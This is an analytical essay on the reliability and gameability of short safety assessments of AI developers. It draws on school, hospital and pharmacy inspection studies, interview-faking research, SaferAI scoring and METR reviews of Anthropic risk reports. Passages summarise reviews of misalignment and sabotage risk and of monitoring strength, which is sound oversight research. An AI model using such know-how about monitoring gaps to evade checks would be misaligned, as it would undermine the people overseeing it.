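Findings about the person judging apply best to companies. An assessor who weighs the same fact differently at different times will probably do so whether she is reading about a patient or a company. Studies of inspectors offer better evidence than studies of job interviews on how much assessors of organisations disagree with each other.

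### Two inspectors in the same school

Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, introduced one-day inspections in 2015 for schools it had previously rated good. The inspector starts by assuming that the school is still good. At the end of the visit, she confirms the rating unless she needs more evidence for it or thinks the school may be outstanding, in which case she converts the visit into a full inspection.

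Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) compared the verdicts of two inspectors who worked separately in the same primary school on the same day. Each sent a verdict to a regional office before they compared notes. They agreed in 22 of 24 schools, or 92%. Given how often they chose each verdict, chance would have produced agreement in about 45% of schools. Weighted kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, was 0.795.

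Ofsted had hoped to study about 80 schools but ended up with 24. It arranged 54 inspections, but head teachers opted out of eight, regional offices cancelled 17, and three schools turned out to be too large. Ofsted then left out two of the remaining 26, one because the inspectors had not worked independently and the other because of a possible child safety problem. With so few schools, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 73% and 99%. The schools were also all of similar size and had the same previous rating.

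The inspectors weren't fully independent either. Both attended the opening meeting with the head teacher, although only one of them, the lead inspector, spoke. Some of their agreement therefore came from hearing the same answers, as it does for members of an interview panel.

Still, the result is encouraging for holistic judgment. The inspectors chose their own lines of enquiry and sometimes spent the day very differently, but they usually reached the same verdict. They had a narrow question and a handbook describing each grade, and they could ask for more time. Most ratings of AI developers don't offer that last option, but a board could let its assessor ask for another week instead of making her choose a number.

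Inspectors disagreed most after the opening meeting and agreed more as they saw more of the school. At one school, the deputy head did most of the talking in the meeting. The lead inspector suspected that the head was weak, while the other inspector saw nothing odd. The lead inspector changed her mind after walking around the school with the head. At another school, both inspectors listened to the same leaders, but one thought the school might be outstanding and the other was unsure that it was still good. An assessor who spends her only day at an AI developer in meetings with executives would rely on the kind of evidence that these inspectors disagreed about most.

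The study also contains a little evidence on validity. Both inspectors wanted more evidence that eight of the schools were still good, and full inspections lowered the ratings of six of them. That is a good record, but each full inspection continued from the short one, so it was not an independent check. Ofsted did not fully inspect the 13 schools that both inspectors had confirmed as good, so nobody knows how many problems the short inspections missed.

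In *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019), Ofsted accepts that a standard list of yes-or-no questions might make its inspectors even more consistent, but doubts that it would be the best way to judge the quality of education.

### Hospitals, nursing homes and pharmacies

The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, also asks its inspectors to use expert judgment within broad standards. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, had 286 inspectors read ten short extracts from inspection reports. The inspectors rated each extract on a four-point scale and assigned it to one of five domains, such as safety or leadership. Agreement between individuals was 0.79 for ratings but 0.34 for domains, on a scale where 0 again means chance. In simulated majority votes by groups of five, agreement rose to 0.85 for ratings and 0.55 for domains.

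The disagreement about domains matters when scoring AI developers by category. One inspector noted that a lack of translation services makes care less safe, less responsive and less effective. Similarly, a test report that arrives after a model's release could count under risk assessment, governance or both. A good form would include a rule for where to count it. Without one, one assessor may penalise the late report twice and another not at all.

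Average agreement also hides difficult cases. One extract got a "good" from 93% of inspectors, while another split them almost evenly between "good" and "requires improvement". Inspectors disagreed about how much credit to give for recent efforts to improve. In one inspection, a team member objected to a "good" rating because the department had had three serious preventable errors in six months. A colleague thought the department's measures to prevent another error were the best he had ever seen. Assessors of AI developers need to set a rule for crediting such efforts before they read about an incident.

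Boyd and colleagues also review earlier work on accreditation, in which outside surveyors check a hospital against standards. Two teams that assessed a large Australian teaching hospital at the same time agreed closely. Inspectors of nursing homes agreed well in Australia but poorly in the United States. This may be because inspectors can keep a few broad standards in mind throughout a visit more easily than a long list of detailed ones. An assessor with two days might therefore do better with ten questions than with SaferAI's 65 criteria.

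The Dutch health inspectorate tested whether changing its form would improve agreement between inspectors. In *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments* (Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2014), nursing home inspectors rated 16 written cases on a four-point scale from "no risk" to "very high risk". Half the cases concerned staff professionalism and half pressure ulcers. The researchers assigned inspectors to one of two forms at random. Fifteen used the existing form, and nine used a revised one that worded its checklist positively and required them to complete it before giving a rating.

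Fifteen inspectors later attended a meeting where they ranked sample cases by risk. They had 30 minutes to agree on the order for each topic. Afterwards, they rated 16 similar cases with the old form. The researchers compared all the ratings with a standard that former inspectors had set.

| | Old form | Revised form | Old form after the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one inspector: professionalism | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
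| Reliability of one inspector: pressure ulcers | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correlation with the standard: professionalism | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with the standard: pressure ulcers | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Average difference from the standard: professionalism | −0.26 | +0.77 | +0.85 |
| Average difference from the standard: pressure ulcers | −0.06 | +0.43 | +0.37 |

The revised form made little difference to agreement, perhaps because nobody had trained the inspectors to use it. The meeting helped about as much as adding a second inspector would have. Two inspectors using the old form would have had a reliability of 0.64 for professionalism and 0.52 for pressure ulcers, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. Adding more inspectors after the third helped less. However, the test of the meeting had no control group, and only 15 of the 25 inspectors attended, so practice or the motivation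 of those who attended may explain part of the gain.

After the meeting, inspectors ordered the cases more as the experts did, but their professionalism ratings went from 0.26 points too lenient on average to 0.85 points too harsh. The correlations in the last two rows of the table don't reflect this shift, some of which may be due to the new set of cases.

At the meeting, some inspectors admitted that they never gave "no risk", while others avoided "very high risk" to stay on good terms with an institution. Such habits can reduce a four-point scale to two or three points without anyone noticing.

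The Dutch figures are much lower than the English ones, but this doesn't show that broad standards work better than detailed forms. All the Dutch cases were "slight" or "high" risk, whereas the English extracts covered a wider range of quality, which makes agreement easier.

Earlier Dutch research supports fixed questions more clearly than fixed scales. *Evaluating instruments for regulation of health care in the Netherlands* (Tuijn, Robben et al., 2011) compared a lightly structured form with a highly structured one. Inspectors using the light form covered very different topics from visit to visit and did not always discuss indicators that pointed to a risk. With both forms, the same rating could mean different things. The meta-analysis *Reducing interrater variability and improving health care* (Tuijn, Janssens et al., 2012) found that improving the instrument was especially effective when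 it was highly technical. A questionnaire about safety practice is not highly technical, so assessors may gain more from practising together than from editing the questionnaire further.

The best evidence that the same form can work well or badly depending on who uses it comes from eight public pharmacies in Uganda. *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures* compares certification decisions that inspectors made using a 67-measure form with those of a gold-standard inspector. Inspectors from the central authority matched all eight decisions, but district inspectors matched only three. The gold-standard inspector refused seven of the pharmacies, so an inspector who refused all eight would have matched seven decisions.

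The district inspectors wrongly certified four pharmacies, and in each case differed from the gold standard on just one critical measure. Assessors practising with a form for AI developers should spend the most time on the ratings that can trigger a cap.

### Substitutes for the missing outcome

Most of these studies measured agreement, and those that measured validity used another inspector's opinion as the criterion. A researcher studying AI developers could instead use kept commitments, incidents or a longer review by someone with access to the company, though each would leave out something important.

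It is easiest to check whether a developer has kept its commitments. If a developer promises a test report before every release, anyone who knows the dates of the report and the release can tell whether it kept that promise. But developers write their own commitments, so a developer that promises little can have a perfect record.

Companies also withdraw commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes an exchange about the third version of Anthropic's safety policy. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A researcher who counted only broken commitments would miss this withdrawal. A better method would be to copy out every commitment on the day of the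 assessment and later mark each as kept, broken or withdrawn.

Incidents seem closer to harm, but they can stay hidden for a long time. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026. If an assessor had praised the filters in June 2025, a researcher checking for incidents a year later would not have found this evidence against her assessment.

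Counting incidents can also put honest companies at a disadvantage, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will seem to have more incidents than one that never looks. A researcher could partly correct for this by noting who discovered each incident, how long it had lasted and what the company did next.

### Agreement with a longer inside review

An inside reviewer can see evidence that an outsider can't, and that evidence can change the verdict on a particular safeguard. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with some passages withheld, while METR received the internal version. Anthropic claimed in the report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, had been low as of July.

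Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

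An outsider who read the public version would probably have rated the monitoring too highly, and a better rating scale wouldn't have helped. But this METR review was also a short assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues used only the internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. Among other faults,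 Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

In all three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk. An outsider who simply believed Anthropic would have matched METR every time, so a researcher would learn very little by comparing only their overall verdicts. It is more useful to compare their answers to specific questions, such as how strong the monitoring is, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether the evidence supports the company's claim.

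Inside reviews are imperfect criteria too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A second inside team might have reached a different view, and outsiders can't check which view is better supported.

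In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to companies. She also thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly. She believes a study that only checks claims would miss much of the risk, and that outside investigators should also produce new evidence.

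Few developers have had such a review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which is a much narrower subject than safety maturity. If an inside team ranked four companies on maturity, a random outside ranking would match it exactly one time in 24. One time in six, it would either match exactly or differ only by a swap of two adjacent ranks.

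### What a validation study would look like

A researcher could still learn a good deal from twelve developers by asking assessors to predict many specific events at each one. The study might work like this:

1. **Fix the evidence.** The researcher collects the same kinds of documents for all twelve developers and stops on a set date.
2. **Assign the formats at random.** Each developer gets four assessors, two with a structured form and two who judge holistically. All have two days and work alone.
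3. **Record predictions.** Besides an overall score, each assessor gives the probability that the company will keep each of 20 dated commitments over the next six months.
4. **Judge the outcomes blind.** People who haven't seen the predictions decide which commitments the company kept, broke or withdrew.
5. **Look inside where possible.** At the few companies that allow it, an inside team answers the same questions with access to confidential evidence.

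This would take 96 working days if twelve assessors each covered four developers. The assessors should keep their predictions private until the six months are over, so that no company can respond to them.

The researcher could score each prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a kept promise as 1 and a broken or withdrawn one as 0. Lower scores are better. If the company breaks a promise, an assessor who gave it a 90% chance of being kept scores 0.81, and one who gave it a 60% chance scores 0.36.

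Twelve companies with 20 commitments each would provide 240 outcomes, but a company that breaks one promise is more likely to break others. If outcomes within a company correlate at 0.3, the 240 outcomes contain about as much information as 36 independent ones:

240 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 36

A validity of 0.42 based on 36 independent cases would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.66. The researcher could conclude that the predictions were better than chance, but could not tell by how much. Comparing the two formats would be somewhat easier because both sets of assessors would predict the same events, though the overall scores would still cover only twelve companies.

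The study would be more informative about agreement between assessors, which can be measured without outcome data. Comparing the two assessors who used the same format at each company would show whether the form made them more consistent, and on which questions. An inside team could also help to separate poor judgment from missing evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. If a company agreed, one group of assessors could score the redacted version and another the unredacted version, using the same form. The difference in their average scores would show how much the redactions mattered.

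Schools or hospitals would be a good place to start testing which format predicts better. There are hundreds of them, and inspectorates already carry out full inspections against which the predictions could be checked. A second team that hadn't seen the short assessment's verdict would need to do the full inspections, and would need to include some of the places that had passed.

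## How a known format is gamed, and what limits it

Using the same questions every year makes an assessor's results easier to compare, but it also gives companies time to prepare. Some of that preparation is welcome, because a company that reads the questions may find a weakness and fix it. Gaming means raising the score without improving the practice the assessor wants to measure. Psychologists have studied it extensively in personality tests and less often in job interviews, where applicants also have good reason to look better than they are.

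### How applicants fake

In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion (2007) define faking as consciously distorting answers to score better or make a better impression. They collected 125 examples from earlier research, popular advice books and conversations with 35 job seekers, and built a questionnaire from the clearest ones. In one study, 85 students completed it within 24 hours of a real interview for a job or internship. They rated how much they had used each tactic, from 1 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very great extent").

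| Tactic | Students who used it | Average extent |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending to share the interviewer's opinions | 95% | 2.52 |
| Exaggerating real experience | 86% | 2.05 |
| Inventing experience or skills | 75% | 1.81 |
| Leaving out damaging facts | 74% | 2.06 |
| Borrowing other people's achievements | 34% | 1.38 |

The percentages seem to include anyone who admitted to using a tactic even slightly. A 2 on the scale means "to a little extent", so the average student invented less than that.

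Inventing or borrowing experience appeared to help students in job interviews. Levashina and Campion estimated that a student in a first-round interview who had been through two earlier interviews, and who neither invented nor hid anything, had a 31% chance of a second interview or a job offer. Inventing or borrowing experience "to a little extent" raised the chance to 77%. Hiding damaging facts lowered it to 11%, though that effect could be due to chance. All these figures are rough because they come from only 85 students.

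*Managing and Creating an Image in the Interview* (Swider, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) found that people who made up answers in mock interviews tended to get lower scores from interviewers (a correlation of −0.19), as did those who distorted the truth more mildly (−0.11). Ordinary self-promotion was associated with higher scores (0.20).

Experiments with structured interviews disagree too. Levashina and colleagues describe one from 2004 in which students told to fake scored no higher than honest ones, even when they knew what the interview measured. In another, from 2005, students who answered as if applying for a job scored higher than honest ones, though they distorted their answers less than people do on personality tests. Faking is clearly common, but its effect on results is uncertain. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018), in *Tell me sweet little lies*, noted that few studies had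 examined whether faking changes interviewers' evaluations.

### Follow-up questions as hints

Levashina and Campion expected follow-up questions to discourage faking, because an applicant who invents a story risks being caught when asked for details. They tested this in mock interviews with 151 students. Each interview had ten questions, either all about past behaviour or all situational. In about half the interviews, the interviewer followed every question with a standard prompt, such as "Why?" or "Could you please elaborate?" The students then reported how much they had faked, on the same scale from 1 to 5.

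| | No follow-up questions | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Past-behaviour questions | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Situational questions | 1.65 | 1.98 |

Follow-up questions increased every kind of faking. In informal conversations afterwards, students said they had taken these questions as hints about which answers mattered.

This is awkward for anyone who plans to use neutral follow-up questions, because these prompts were about as neutral as a question can be. However, the interviewers used them after every answer, and using them only after clearly inadequate answers might have a different effect. The type of follow-up probably matters as well, since a company can answer "please elaborate" by saying more but can comply with "please send the record" only if the record exists. The experiment did not test requests for records, but Levashina and colleagues report that fewer candidates try to manage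 the interviewer's impression when they are up for promotion, probably because their employer can check what they say.

### Coaching and guessing the criteria

*Transparency in Structured Interviews* (Klehe, König and colleagues, 2008) describes coaching for promotion interviews in a large city's police and fire departments. Every candidate received a list of the knowledge and skills that the interview covered. The departments also offered a two-hour session with practice interviews, feedback and a discussion of the scoring guidelines. Candidates who attended scored higher than those who declined, but they may have been more motivated to begin with, so the coaching may explain only part of the difference.

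Some applicants work out the criteria without help. Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues (2014), in *Why do Situational Interviews Predict Job Performance?*, gave 97 people a mock interview with six situational questions, then asked them to write down what they thought each question measured. All had a job or had recently had one, so the researchers could also ask their supervisors how well they worked.

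People who guessed the criteria better did slightly better in the interview, with a correlation of 0.23. Melchers, Kleinmann and colleagues similarly found that the same person scored higher on questions whose purpose they had recognised. The employer wanted to measure perseverance, assertiveness and organising ability, not skill at guessing, but that skill also correlated with supervisors' ratings, at 0.29. The interview itself correlated with those ratings at 0.24, and with 97 people the difference between the two figures means little. The simplest explanation for the link between guessing and ratings is that employees also have to work out what their boss wants.

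When Ingold and colleagues statistically removed the effect of applicants guessing what the interview measured, its correlation with job performance dropped from 0.24 to 0.19. They therefore advise employers not to reveal what they are measuring, because revealing it would remove a useful difference between applicants.

Klehe and colleagues tested disclosure directly in a training programme for German graduates looking for work. In the larger of two studies, the researchers told 159 people before each question whether it concerned planning, leadership or cooperation, and did not tell 110 others. The informed group averaged 3.60 out of 5 across all the interview ratings, and the uninformed group averaged 3.29. Disclosure may account for less than the full 0.31-point difference, because the researchers assigned people by availability, not at random, and the informed group had also done better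 in group discussions and an office exercise before the interviews.

When everyone knew the criteria, interview scores rose and the ratings of the three qualities became more distinct from one another. The ratings predicted performance in those exercises about equally well in both groups, with average correlations of 0.22 for the informed group and 0.24 for the uninformed. The exercises measured the same three qualities as the interview, so this result might not hold for a whole job.

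Klehe and colleagues were more concerned that rankings can be distorted when only some applicants know the criteria. They expect this when a well-known employer keeps the same interview for a long time. Levashina and colleagues point out that applicants already post interview questions online, and that a highly structured interview has only a small set of questions to leak.

The finding about guessing criteria applies only partly to companies. A developer whose staff are good at working out what an assessor wants will probably also be good at complying with regulations. That skill is less useful for recognising a danger nobody has listed.

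### Answers written by AI

Chatbots make it much easier to prepare a polished answer. Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, looked for signs of this in large samples of job applicants who took two cognitive tests and one personality test before or after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Average scores changed too little to matter in practice, and not always in the same direction. The researchers found no meaningful evidence of widespread cheating.

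This is reassuring for employers who use such tests, although a small number of successful cheats would hardly affect the average. It is weaker evidence about safety surveys, because they ask for written explanations, which chatbots produce easily, and a company can take weeks to reply.

SaferAI publishes its criteria, its scores and a suggestion for improving each score, so an AI developer could give all of this to its own chatbot and ask for a framework that would score higher. An assessor can ask for evidence that existed before she sent her questions, such as the email in which someone approved a release. She shouldn't try to guess whether a chatbot wrote the framework, since a chatbot's draft may still describe what the company does.

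### Charm instead of preparation

An assessor who worries about rehearsed answers might prefer to keep her criteria private and form an overall view. Companies then couldn't tailor their answers to a rubric, but they could still try to impress her.

Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009) combined studies of how applicants' appearance and behaviour relate to interview ratings in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*. They concluded that self-presentation affects ratings particularly strongly in unstructured interviews. Levashina and colleagues report that verbal tactics had a correlation with ratings of 0.27 in interviews with little structure and 0.17 in highly structured ones. For nonverbal tactics, such as smiling and eye contact, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.30.

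Structure therefore reduces the effect of charm without removing it. Levashina and colleagues ran their own analysis of structured interviews, covering 2,202 people, and found that self-promotion still correlated with ratings at 0.26. They also caution against treating all of that correlation as bias. An applicant who promotes herself by describing a real achievement well also gives the interviewer useful information.

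A developer could charm an assessor by having her spend the day with its most famous safety researcher, or by volunteering a few minor faults so that it seems candid about everything. Reading only documents would protect her from personal charm, but not from good writing. The influence of charm is also harder to trace afterwards. Readers can find and object to a sentence in a framework that wins a company points from SaferAI, but even the assessor may not know that a pleasant lunch raised the holistic grade she gave.

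### How text can buy points

In *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion propose that faking depends on capacity, willingness and opportunity. Large developers have policy staff who can write a convincing framework, and customers and regulators may reward the developers for it. How much opportunity they have to fake depends on the assessment's format.

Companies have some opportunity to game SaferAI's assessment because it scores whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that a company could get credit for promising outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. The paper also warns that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

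A small change in wording can alter the ranking. For example, Google DeepMind scored no more than 10% for explaining why its framework leaves out certain risks. In the 2025 score sheet on risk identification, that criterion carries 5% of the total weight. If Google DeepMind wrote a thorough explanation and its score on the criterion rose to 75%, its overall score would rise by at least

0.05 × (75 − 10) = 3.25 percentage points

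That would take it from 20% to about 23%, past Meta's 21%, without changing any test or safeguard. Writing the explanation could help someone notice a neglected risk, but it would not by itself make a model safer.

A company could gain far more by copying the best passage that any company has published on each criterion. Together, those passages would score 54%, while the highest score of any single company is Anthropic's 34%. SaferAI wants companies to adopt one another's best practices, so it has little reason to object if they also borrow the wording. But someone who reads only the frameworks can't tell whether a company adopted the practices or only copied the text.

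California law makes empty promises somewhat riskier, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is a small sum for companies of this size, and it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to write "may" instead of "will", while SaferAI's scoring gives them a reason to write "will".

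The AI Safety Index is open to gaming in other ways. Five of its ten indicators on information sharing concern voluntary steps, such as signing the EU's code of practice, endorsing a public statement or answering the index's own survey. A company can do some of these in a day. The index also keeps most of its indicators from one edition to the next, so companies know roughly what to expect. Its reviewers can limit gaming somewhat by weighing what a company does against what it writes. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' conduct, which made stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice.

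### Why improvement and gaming look alike

G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third in SaferAI's ranking with 24%. Its best score was 38% on governance, second to Anthropic's 49% and well above the median of 20%.

There are at least three possible explanations for G42's result. SaferAI may have taught G42 how to manage risk, in which case the score reflects real progress. G42 may have learned mainly which phrases SaferAI likes. Or the people who advised G42 and the people who scored it may have shared an idea of what a good framework contains. None of these explanations requires bad faith, and all three would produce much the same document and the same 24% score.

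Only evidence from outside a framework can show whether it is good and followed, or just written to score well. If G42's framework makes someone responsible for a risk, an assessor could ask what that person decided last quarter. She could also have the framework scored on criteria SaferAI didn't help design. If G42 still came third, its framework would probably be good by most standards, not just SaferAI's, but she still wouldn't know whether G42 follows it.

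Whole rounds of assessment can be equally hard to interpret. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that its survey was already influencing companies' internal discussions. He took replies from more than half of the nine companies as a sign of interest. The companies may have been discussing how to fix weaknesses or how to word their answers, and quite possibly both.

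### Promises without records

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite the promise in its framework to share evaluation results. An assessor who read only the framework would have given xAI credit for that promise.

xAI also removed a standard by which outsiders could have judged the model. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on tests of cyberattack skills exceeded them. The final version, released in August 2025, left those thresholds out. An assessor who started work in September and read only the current document would have found no threshold for Grok 4 to exceed. xAI may have had a good reason for the change, but an assessor can ask about it only if she knows that the draft existed.

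Similar changes have happened at companies with higher scores. According to Axios, the index's reviewers say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at certain danger thresholds. The companies may have meant those commitments when they made them. But a company that earns credit for a promise one year and drops it the next still benefits from the first year's score, unless someone compares the two versions.

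### A simple model

A developer's score can be thought of as the sum of two parts:

score = practice + presentation

Practice is what the assessor wants to measure. Presentation is everything else that changes the score, such as skilful writing, coaching or charm. Suppose that the two are unrelated and that only practice affects the later outcome. If V is the validity of a perfect measure of practice, and s with a subscript is the standard deviation of each part across developers, then

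validity of the score = V × s_practice / √(s_practice² + s_presentation²)

The table shows the result if V is 0.50.

| Spread of presentation | Validity of the score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Half the spread of practice | 0.45 |
| Equal to the spread of practice | 0.35 |
| Twice the spread of practice | 0.22 |

Presentation lowers validity only when it helps some developers more than others. If every developer hires a good writer and gains ten points, the ranking stays the same, though more of them will reach a fixed pass mark. This fits what Klehe and colleagues found when everyone in a group knew the criteria.

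Uneven knowledge of the format does more harm. Suppose practice has a standard deviation of ten points and half the developers gain 20 points from knowing the format. The standard deviation of presentation is then also ten points, and validity falls from 0.50 to 0.35. If nine in ten developers know the format, the standard deviation of presentation is six points and validity is 0.43. An assessor who can't keep her criteria secret should therefore make sure that every developer has them.

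Presentation reduces validity less if well-run companies also present themselves better. If practice and presentation have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, validity is 0.43. If the correlation is −0.5 because weak companies put the most effort into presentation, validity is 0.25. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI developers.

The model also explains why comparisons between similar companies are the easiest to game. If regulation brought all developers up to roughly the same standard, their safety practice would vary less, and the same amount of polish would affect the ranking more.

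### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to limit how many points a company can earn with text alone. The earlier scale for the power to halt a release does this by requiring a dated record for any score above 3. Employers can do something similar with application forms. *Tell Me Some More* (Levashina, Morgeson and Campion, 2012) discusses a technique that requires applicants to support their answers with further information. Requiring records mainly disadvantages young companies, which may have sound procedures but few records. Companies may also refuse to release confidential documents, and the assessor needs time to read the ones she gets.

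An assessor can publish her standards and withhold her exact questions. For example, the standard might be that tests for dangerous capabilities finish before release, and the question might be when the biological tests for the second most recent model finished. A company that prepared for every such question would need accurate dates for all its tests, and by then it would have done much of what the standard requires. Klehe and colleagues' results suggest that assessors can reveal general criteria without losing much accuracy. Companies assessed early could still leak the specific questions to those assessed later, so every company should receive them on the same day.

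Random sampling stops a company from choosing its best examples. Suppose a developer has 20 test reports, five of which it finished after the model's release. If the company picks four reports to show, the assessor may see no late ones. If she picks four at random, the chance that she finds at least one late report is

1 − (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17) = 72%

If only one of the 20 reports is late, the chance of finding it is 20%. A small sample is therefore likely to reveal a habit but miss an isolated failure. The company also has to provide a complete list of its reports, which the assessor should check against public release dates. Sampling also takes more of the company's time, because staff have to find documents that nobody had prepared for an outsider.

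Separate interviews make it harder to rehearse a story. A company can tell four employees to name the head of safety as the person who can halt a release, but it is much harder to prepare all four for questions about what happened when a particular test ran late. The assessor should choose the employees herself and interview them one after another, so that they have little time to compare answers. Four interviews of 45 minutes take three hours, a large part of a two-day assessment. Answers may conflict because employees fear the consequences of speaking openly or because honest people remember events differently, so the assessor should ask for the relevant record before deciding whether to lower the score.

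She can also rotate the questions. If she has 30 questions and draws ten at random each year, a company that has perfected its answers to last year's ten will face only three or four of them again. But after three years, about 70% of the questions will have come up, so she will have to keep writing new ones. Rotation also makes it harder to follow a company over time. If the questions differ in difficulty by a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale, the draw alone could easily change the average of ten by 0.2 points from one year to the next. Keeping a few questions fixed would show how much of the change came from the draw, but companies would learn to prepare for those.

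Past promises are easy to check because many are public. An assessor can save each version of a framework, including drafts, and compare it with what the company did. In xAI's case, this would have revealed both the missing model card and the missing thresholds. She should score how demanding the promises were separately from how many the company kept, because a developer that promises little can easily keep a perfect record. She should also ask for a reason whenever a promise disappears. A new company has no past promises to check, and one with new leadership may object to answering for old ones.

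Some of these remedies reduce the influence of presentation but add random error. Random sampling, for example, makes a careful company look careless if the assessor happens to draw its one bad report. Suppose, in the model, that presentation varies as much as practice and that a remedy halves the spread of presentation. Validity rises from 0.35 to 0.41 if the remedy also adds random error with that halved spread, but falls to 0.33 if the random error varies as much as practice.

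### The conflict with fairness and replication

Keeping questions secret makes gaming harder, but companies can reasonably complain about a grade if they didn't know what it would depend on. Similarly, Levashina and colleagues report that job applicants consider interviews fairer when they know what the interviewer is looking for. Secrecy also makes assessments less useful for improving safety, because a company can't act on criteria it has never seen.

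An assessor has to decide what her score is mainly for. If she wants companies to improve, she should publish as much as possible and accept that some will improve only their wording. If a buyer or insurer is relying on her to predict how a company will behave, she has more reason to keep the exact questions private.

A format can also be unfair even if nobody games it. Mistral told Axios that the index's approach penalises companies like itself that release their models' weights, because their customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. Mistral is still responsible for testing its own models, but its objection suggests that assessors should let companies challenge the standards before scoring starts, even if the companies can't see the questions.

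Replication is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Outsiders can check SaferAI's scores because both the frameworks and the reasons are public. If an assessment relied on secret questions, confidential records and private interviews, they would have to trust the assessor not to favour anyone. She can reduce the problem by giving her questions to a third party before the round begins, which would prove that she didn't change them to suit a particular company. She can also publish the questions after the round, though she would then need new ones for the next. A second assessor could score the same sample of confidential records on the company's premises. That would roughly double the cost of this part, but it would provide a measure of how well assessors agree, which the main public ratings lack.

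When assessors also advise companies, their clients get the best preview of the format. SaferAI disclosed its work for G42, so readers can take that into account. It would be safer to give every company the same advice and have people from another organisation score the client. But few people know enough to do this work, and many of them may already have advised a developer.

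## A two-day assessment worked through with numbers

The AI developer in this example, Pellam, is invented, as are the assessors and their scores. Pellam has 400 staff, a published safety framework and about three model releases a year. An insurer has sent three assessors, Adeyemi, Brandt and Castillo, to Pellam's offices for two days.

Software engineering has a precedent for assessments this short. Rout, Tuffley and colleagues (2000), in *The Rapid Assessment of Software Process Capability*, describe one-day maturity assessments of 25 small software companies, most with about a dozen staff. Each assessment covered eight processes, such as risk management and quality assurance, and took two assessors about 27 hours in total, including preparation and the report. When the team fully assessed two of the companies, the results were "highly consistent" with the one-day ones. Two companies is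 a very small sample, though, and *An evaluation of the RAPID assessment-based process improvement method for small firms* calls such assessments "low-rigour".

An AI developer is much harder to assess than a software company with a dozen staff. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even their lowest level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The three assessors will spend 54 hours on Pellam. They can check whether a sample of records matches what Pellam says it does, but they can't rule out concealment, and they should state this in their report.

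### The plan

Before the visit, Pellam sends an organisation chart and a complete list of its test reports, release decisions and incident reports from the past 18 months. The assessors use the chart to choose whom to interview.

| Time | What the assessors do |
|---|---|
| Week before | Each reads the same documents for four hours and enters provisional scores alone |
| Day 1, 9:00–9:30 | They check the list against public release dates and draw 12 records at random, four of each kind |
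| 9:30–12:30 | Each interviews two engineers, one at a time, and writes up notes after each interview |
| 13:30–16:30 | Each reads the 12 records alone, at about 15 minutes per record |
| 16:30–17:00 | Each asks Pellam for up to three more records |
| Day 2, 9:00–12:00 | Each interviews two managers, one at a time |
| 13:00–14:00 | Each reads the extra records |
| 14:00–15:00 | Each enters final scores alone, with the evidence for each |
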